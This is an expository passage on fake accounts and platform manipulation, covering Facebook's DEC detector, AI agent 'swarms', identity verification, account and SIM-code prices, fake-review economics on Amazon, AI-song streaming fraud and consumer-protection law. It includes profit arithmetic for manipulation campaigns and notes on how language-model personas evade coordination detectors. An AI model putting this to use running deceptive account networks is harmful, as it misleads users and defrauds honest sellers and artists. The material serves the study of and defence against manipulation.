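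Xu and colleagues tested DEC on accounts that had got past Facebook's earlier checks. At 95 percent precision, it found 50 percent of the abusive accounts. Without the second training stage, it found 22 percent, and a model based on the accounts' own behavior never reached that precision. But half of the test accounts were abusive, compared with about 5 percent on Facebook. At that rate, only about half of the accounts flagged at the same threshold would be abusive. The live system's precision was at least 97 percent, so it presumably used a stricter threshold and caught a smaller share of abusive accounts.

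To measure DEC's effect, Facebook's staff labeled a random sample of 20,000 users every day for a month. On average, 3.8 percent of accounts were abusive, including hijacked accounts as well as fake ones. With the accounts that DEC had caught added back, the share would have been 5.2 percent, so DEC reduced the number of active abusive accounts by an estimated 27 percent. The estimate assumes that no other system would have caught the same accounts and that attackers didn't create more accounts to replace them.

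Attackers used to adapt to Facebook's new detectors within hours. Xu and colleagues saw no sign of this with DEC, though they tracked its performance for only a month.

### Accounts run by language models

Methods for detecting coordinated accounts look for similarities too strong to be coincidence. The method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) can use any trace of behavior that accounts share. Language models make it easier to give each account its own writing style, interests and schedule, which leaves fewer shared traces.

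In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of "swarms" of AI agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents would pursue a shared goal with little human supervision and adjust to people's reactions. According to the paper, varied posting times and natural slang could defeat older detectors that look for synchrony. However, agents that serve many customers would still have to like or follow the same things, and FRAUDAR doesn't depend on when they do so or what they write.

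Evidence on how well people recognize such accounts is limited. Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which people rated falsehoods written by language models as more human-like than those written by people. The participants rated individual texts, but someone who sees an account for months has more chances to notice something odd.

Outsiders also rarely have the data to study real campaigns, so *IO Factory* (2026) simulates them and leaves claims about real ones to later research. Schroeder and colleagues recommend testing detectors on simulated swarms. Such tests could reveal weaknesses, but a detector trained on simulations may learn patterns specific to the simulator, just as detectors trained on template profiles learn the templates.

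The warning is partly a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms conditional. They note that Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that one percent of users saw 70 percent of its content. They think AI could overcome the limits of that human-run campaign.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which focuses on Africa, distinguishes swarms from groups of fake personas that people still direct and from human-led campaigns that use generative AI. In *AI swarms and the myth of the online public square*, the blogger pixelraider objects that the *Science* paper's warning about swarms assumes online discussion once reflected what people really believed. The paper doesn't depend on that assumption, since it describes a public sphere already strained by decades of technological disruption and democratic decline.

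Fear of AI accounts can also harm genuine users. Schroeder and colleagues point out that people can discredit opponents by calling them bots, and that real grassroots campaigns often produce sudden bursts of similar activity. They recommend that platforms tell users when a detector has flagged their accounts and let them contest the flag.

### Phones, devices and proof of personhood

A platform can ask for proof of who controls an account instead of inferring it. Phone verification shows that someone could read a message sent to a particular number. It limits sybil accounts only if numbers are hard to get, and attackers can buy accounts that have already passed. It also doesn't keep hijacked accounts out for long. In each of SynchroTrap's five uses, 5 to 15 percent of the accounts it caught were caught again later. Some had passed a CAPTCHA or text-message check in between, though their real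 owners may have completed the check.

Device attestation uses a key stored in a phone's hardware to sign a message from the platform, which shows that the request comes from a genuine device instead of a program imitating one. An attacker then needs real phones, which makes each account more expensive, but attestation doesn't show that a person is using the phone. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus describes Doublespeed, a company that advertises control of "thousands of social accounts" through physical devices. Attestation also excludes people whose phones are too old or modified to pass.

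Proof of personhood aims to show that each account belongs to a different human being. An issuer might check an identity document or scan a person's eyes, then make sure that the person hasn't registered before. A personhood credential lets people use the result without revealing who they are. In one design, the person's device holds a secret key $k$ and creates a pseudonym for website $s$,

$$p_s=H(k,s)$$

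where $H$ is a function that is practically impossible to reverse. The device proves that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing $k$. Someone who tries to open a second account on the same site gets the same pseudonym again, while two sites can't tell that their pseudonyms belong to one person.

The credential hides a person's identity from websites, but its issuer may still need sensitive information. Schroeder and colleagues warn that biometric checks create privacy risks, that millions of people online lack identity documents, and that real-name rules endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They still consider stronger proof of identity one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, and suggest letting verified people post anonymously.

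Verified people can also sell or lend their accounts. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces, with a total value of more than $64 million. Repeating the identity check periodically would make resale harder, because the buyer would need the original person's help to pass it. But it wouldn't stop what *IO Factory* calls cyborg propaganda, in which real people's accounts spread content that a central organizer has shaped with AI, because each account could belong to a different, verified person.

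### Removals and the accounts that remain

Platforms often report how many fake accounts they have removed, but this doesn't show how many are left. Xu and colleagues report that Facebook removed 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most within minutes of registration. Facebook estimated that abusive accounts still made up about 5 percent of its monthly active users. Removals had fallen about 40 percent from 2.2 billion in early 2019, while the share that remained had changed little.

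Suppose attackers create $a$ accounts a day, the platform blocks a share $q$ of them at once, and the rest last $L$ days on average. The number active at any time is about

$$F=a(1-q)L$$

If attackers create 10 million accounts a day, and the platform blocks 99.9 percent at once and catches the rest after 100 days, one million fake accounts are active at any time. Blocking 99.95 percent at once would reduce that to 500,000. In the long run, however, the platform removes 10 million accounts a day in both cases, because it eventually catches every account. The number of removals therefore measures how many accounts attackers create, even if detection improves.

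A random sample of users gives a better estimate of how many fake accounts remain. With a sample of 20,000 users, of whom 3.8 percent are judged fake, the margin of sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points. Reviewers may fail to recognize fakes, which is a larger source of uncertainty. They would count a convincing persona generated by a language model as genuine, so the number of such accounts could grow without raising either removals or the estimated share of fakes.

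## What manipulation costs and what it pays

A platform can discourage manipulation without finding every fake account, as long as an attack costs more than it earns. For someone promoting a product, the expected profit is roughly

$$\Pi=m\,s\,T-n\,p-q\,F$$

Here $m$ is the profit on each sale, $s$ is the number of extra sales per day while the system promotes the product, and $T$ is the number of days the promotion lasts. The attacker buys $n$ accounts at $p$ each and has a probability $q$ of paying a penalty $F$.

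### How long a promotion has to last

In a hypothetical example, an attacker buys 100 accounts for 50 cents each, and they bring two extra sales a day at a profit of $8 per sale. The chance of a $5,000 penalty is 1 percent. The accounts cost $50 and the expected penalty is another $50, so at $16 a day the attack breaks even after 6.25 days.

The table is for an attacker who adds the profiles just before the platform retrains its model. The promotion ends at the first retraining after the platform deletes the accounts.

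| Retraining | Accounts deleted after | Days promoted | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every night | 10 days | 10 | $60 |
| Every night | 5 days | 5 | −$20 |
| Every week | 10 days | 14 | $124 |
| Every week | 5 days | 7 | $12 |
| Every night, ignoring accounts less than a week old | 10 days | 3 | −$52 |

Deleting the accounts five days sooner makes the attack unprofitable if the platform retrains every night. If it retrains every week, the attack still pays, because the model keeps what it learned from the fakes until the next retraining. Weekly retraining helps the platform only if it finds the accounts before the model trains on them, in which case the attacker loses the whole $100. Ignoring new accounts for a week also works, but it delays learning from honest newcomers. With online learning, an item can stay promoted after the platform deletes the fake accounts.

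If ten customers of the same seller share the accounts in the first row, each pays $5 instead of $50, and the profit rises to $105. The model leaves out genuine ratings, which could prolong the promotion if buyers like the product or end it if they don't.

### Prices of accounts and engagement

Fake accounts have been cheap for a long time. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, monitored 27 merchants who sold Twitter accounts in bulk. With Twitter's permission, the researchers bought 121,027 accounts over ten months, typically for $40 per thousand, according to a summary by the RCMP, Canada's federal police. During their active months, the merchants appeared to have registered 10 to 20 percent of the accounts Twitter later flagged for spam. They earned between $127,000 and $459,000.

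Vendors with banks of SIM cards sell the text-message codes that most platforms now require from new users. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of these prices covering 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost on average $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and photo ID rules. Worldwide, the average was $0.12 for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

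These prices understate the cost of a working account because some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large provider's codes worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. If a code costs 26 cents and the buyer also pays for failures, a working account costs about $1.24 at a 21 percent success rate and 29 cents at 90 percent. Much of the difference comes from virtual phone numbers, which are cheap but now blocked by many platforms.

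Demand also affects prices. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of verifications rose by an average of 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp, where users can see which country a phone number comes from. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily post about another's politics.

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research center in Riga, regularly buys fake engagement to test how platforms respond. Between September and November 2025, it bought comments, likes, shares, views and followers for 126 of its own non-political posts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports that 30,011 accounts delivered about 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views for €252. That would be about a quarter of a cent per action, but the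 study also gives €252 as the total for a separate test with advertisements, so the exact cost is uncertain.

| Platform | Price of an account (euro cents) | Accounts removed after five weeks | Engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
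| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |

The study gives two different figures for the engagement left on TikTok. At the price of fake TikTok accounts, a network of 27,000, the number TikTok removed after Romania's annulled election, would cost about €1,900, not counting the work of running it.

On average, the platforms removed 50 percent of the accounts, up from 13 percent in 2024. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted almost all the accounts but left 70 percent of their engagement in place. If a ranking still counts that engagement, it can keep promoting the posts. The test measured how much engagement arrived and how long it stayed, but not whether it led the platforms to show the posts to more people.

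### How cheap accounts hurt newcomers

Accounts that are easy to replace also hurt honest users. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied communities in which people deal repeatedly with strangers and can return under a new name at any time. If everyone trusted newcomers, a cheat could exploit that trust, drop the name and start again. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from members with established reputations. Friedman and Resnick proved that, under their assumptions, no other arrangement sustains much more cooperation.

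A simple inequality shows the connection to account prices. If a cheat gains $g$ before losing a name, a new name costs $p$, and the dues cost a newcomer $d$, cheating repeatedly doesn't pay when

$$p+d\ge g$$

Suppose a manipulator gains $10 from each fake account. If a new account costs 10 cents, the dues must be at least $9.90, and every honest newcomer has to pay them too. If an account costs $4.93, dues of $5.07 are enough. Higher account prices let a site treat newcomers better, but they also keep out people who can't afford to join.

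Recommenders impose dues when they give new accounts little influence, as the influence limiter and the week's wait in the profit example both do.

### What fake reviews earn Amazon sellers

Opening an account is only a small part of the cost of a convincing fake review on Amazon, because the reviewer also has to buy the product. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. On an average day they found about 23 active groups, which had about 16,000 members each and together posted roughly 13,000 requests. The reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets a refund through PayPal. For about 15 percent of the products, sellers also paid reviewers cash, averaging $6.24.

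If the seller pays no extra cash, the number of additional genuine sales needed to cover one fake review is

$$Q=\frac{1-\lambda+\tau+f+c}{\lambda-c}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the price left after production costs, $\tau$ is sales tax, $f$ is PayPal's fee and $c$ is Amazon's commission. He and colleagues used 6.56 percent for tax, 2.9 percent for PayPal and 8 percent for Amazon. For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, a fake review costs the seller about $19.37, and each genuine sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 sales. If the product costs $20 to make, a sale earns only $3 and the seller needs 8.1. Sellers of cheaply made products therefore have more to gain from fake reviews.

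The same arithmetic makes attacks on rivals expensive. To post a verified one-star review of a competitor's $25 product, the attacker would pay about $27 with tax and fees, and the competitor would keep the proceeds of the sale. Any customers put off by the review might also buy from a seller other than the attacker. He and colleagues give this as a reason to expect few fake negative reviews in this market.

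The researchers followed about 1,500 products, most of them neither new nor badly rated. When recruitment began, the products had a median of 45 reviews and an average rating of 4.4 stars. Weekly new reviews roughly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. In *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation*, a thesis that includes a later version of the study, Sherry He (2023) estimated that the products' position numbers in search results fell by about a third in the first two weeks, equivalent to moving from 30th place to 20th.

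Many sellers who recruited fake reviewers also cut prices and bought advertisements at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the reviews. A better test came in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, and without its normal delay. Sellers who had just begun recruiting gained few lasting reviews, so their products could serve as a comparison group. After matching similar products, the thesis compared 48 from this group with 987 others. Fake reviews lowered the sales rank number, where 1 is the best seller, by 31 percent relative to the comparison group.

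This is good evidence that the reviews raised sales, especially since the thesis's analysis showed no such effect when repeated with made-up purge dates. But the comparison group is small, and all its sellers began recruiting as the pandemic was disrupting trade. A change in sales rank also doesn't translate directly into a number of sales.

The gains in ratings and sales faded after recruitment ended. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70 percent, with many reviewers complaining about poor quality or wasted money. Two months later, one-star ratings made up more than 20 percent of new ratings for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days. These results suggest that the fake reviews mostly promoted poor products, although new sellers could in principle use them to get a good product noticed.

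Amazon eventually deleted 43 percent of these products' reviews, compared with 23 percent for similar products not seen recruiting reviewers. The median delay before deletion was 53 days, while the median recruitment campaign lasted six days. The products kept most of their improved search position for at least two months after recruitment stopped. In terms of the profit model, Amazon found many of the fake reviews too late to make the promotion unprofitable.

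### Harm to shoppers

Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, tested how fake reviews affect choices. They asked 10,000 people in the UK to choose among five equally priced headphones, dash-cams or vacuum cleaners on a site resembling Amazon. The consumer group Which? had rated one of the five a "Best Buy" and another a "Don't Buy," but participants didn't see these labels. To encourage careful choices, the study gave participants a chance of receiving the product they chose.

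Inflating the bad product's star rating raised the share of people who chose it by 5.8 percentage points, or 55 percent. Adding fake written reviews raised it by about 6 more points. To estimate shoppers' losses, the researchers gave another 1,000 people full information about the products and asked what each was worth to them. Inflated stars and fake text together cost shoppers about 12 cents per dollar spent. A warning with tips on spotting fake reviews reduced that loss by 44 percent. Frequent online shoppers were more easily misled than others.

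The loss is probably smaller in a real market than in the study, where prices were fixed and every participant who saw fake reviews chose among only five products, one of them bad and heavily promoted. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, modeled Amazon with shoppers who already doubt ratings and sellers who adjust their prices. They estimated a net loss of about $0.24, or 1 percent of the median purchase price. In their simulations, the median product with fake reviews cost $0.23 more than it would have without any fakes on the site, and the median honest product cost $0.06 less. Lower prices on honest products made up for only part of the harm from bad purchases.

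Honest sellers also lost an average of 4.4 percent in unit sales, while sellers who bought reviews gained an average of 27.2 percent, according to model estimates reported in the UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*.

### Royalty fraud in music streaming

On music services, fake plays can earn money directly. Many services divide a pool of royalties according to each track's share of all plays. If the pool is $V$, genuine plays number $G$ and a fraudster adds $B$ fake ones, the fraudster receives

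$$V\,\frac{B}{G+B}$$

Suppose a pool of $1 million covers 199 million genuine plays. Adding a million fake plays would earn $5,000, all of it taken from the other artists, even if no one ever heard the tracks.

Michael Smith of North Carolina did this on a large scale. He used AI to create hundreds of thousands of songs and set up thousands of accounts to stream them continuously. Prosecutors, who charged him in September 2024, described billions of fraudulent plays (Complete Music Update, *American man pleads guilty to multi-million dollar streaming fraud*). He needed so many songs because a streaming service would notice an abnormal number of plays of any one song, according to The Washington Times (2026).

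On March 19, 2026, Smith pleaded guilty in New York to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million. The charge carries up to five years in prison, and the judge set sentencing for July 29, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m using hundreds of thousands of AI songs*.

The case is strong evidence that fake accounts can earn royalties, but little evidence about whether they can change recommendations. If each play paid half a cent, $8 million would require 1.6 billion plays. Spread over 200,000 songs, that is 8,000 plays each, perhaps too few to promote any one song much. Someone promoting a song to real listeners would concentrate the plays on it. Royalty fraud can still affect a recommender if the service trains on the fake plays, since the model may learn that songs played by the same fake accounts belong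 together.

The French streaming service Deezer found that up to 85 percent of plays of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. This figure depends on Deezer's ability to recognize both AI tracks and fake plays. In September 2026, the music industry launched the Streaming Integrity Initiative, a joint effort against such fraud.

### Platforms' mixed incentives

A shopping site earns a commission on sales that fake reviews bring in, so removing the reviews can cost it money. In the model by Gandhi and colleagues, Amazon's revenue rises both when shoppers trust ratings more and when fake reviews mislead them. Quietly deleting the fakes hurts revenue most in the short run, because the misleading ratings disappear while shoppers remain as suspicious as before. The most profitable policy would be to convince shoppers that ratings are reliable without removing many fakes.

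Estimates of whether Amazon benefits from fake reviews have changed. In the 2024 draft, Amazon would lose a little revenue if fake reviews and the mistrust they cause disappeared. A year later, Gandhi and colleagues concluded that fake reviews "ultimately harm the platform," though they still found that its incentive to act was limited. The effect on Amazon's revenue therefore seems to depend on how the model represents shoppers and sellers.

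Amazon says it spent more than $500 million and employed over 8,000 people to reduce fraud and abuse in 2019. But Sherry He's thesis found no sign that it banned sellers who bought reviews or lowered their products in search results. Lowering a product's search position when Amazon deletes its fake reviews would shorten the promotion, which the thesis suggests could make buying reviews highly unprofitable.

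New features can also change how much sellers gain from fake reviews. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* reports that after AI-written review summaries were introduced, sellers who manipulated reviews improved their sales rank significantly more than their competitors.

### Consumer law and enforcement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its first case over paid fake reviews in February 2019, against a weight-loss supplement company that had bought them on Amazon. A rule in force since October 2024 bans buying and selling fake reviews, with penalties of up to almost $52,000 per violation. It also bans buying fake followers or views for commercial purposes. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations.

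A penalty of that size could deter sellers even if enforcement were rare. The attack in the first row of the profit table earns $110 before any penalty, so with a $52,000 fine it would lose money on average if the chance of being fined were more than about one in 470. But many sellers are hard for US authorities to reach. He and colleagues found trademark records for the sellers of about 70 percent of the products they followed, and 84 percent of those products came from sellers in China.

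In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews since April 2025 and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover without going to court. It had been investigating fake reviews under older law since 2020, and in 2025 it obtained formal commitments from Google and Amazon to act against them. The UK has also passed a law against SIM farms, which the University of Cambridge describes as the first in Europe. If the law raises the price of a British verification, the Cambridge index should show the increase.

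The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that fake accounts pose to elections and public debate. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly because the checkmarks X sells misled users about whether an account was verified. The Commission's investigation of TikTok over Romania's election deals more directly with manipulated recommendations.

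Authorities have more trouble reaching the sellers of fake engagement, who mostly take payment in cryptocurrency. Latvia's financial intelligence unit could fully trace only four of the ten payments in the NATO center's test. It estimated that one provider, apparently based in Russia, had received about $265,000 in two years.

It is too early to credit the EU law with the rise in removals that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues measured in 2025. VKontakte, based in Russia, removed a larger share of fake accounts than any other platform in the test, while TikTok, which the law covers, removed only 4 percent.
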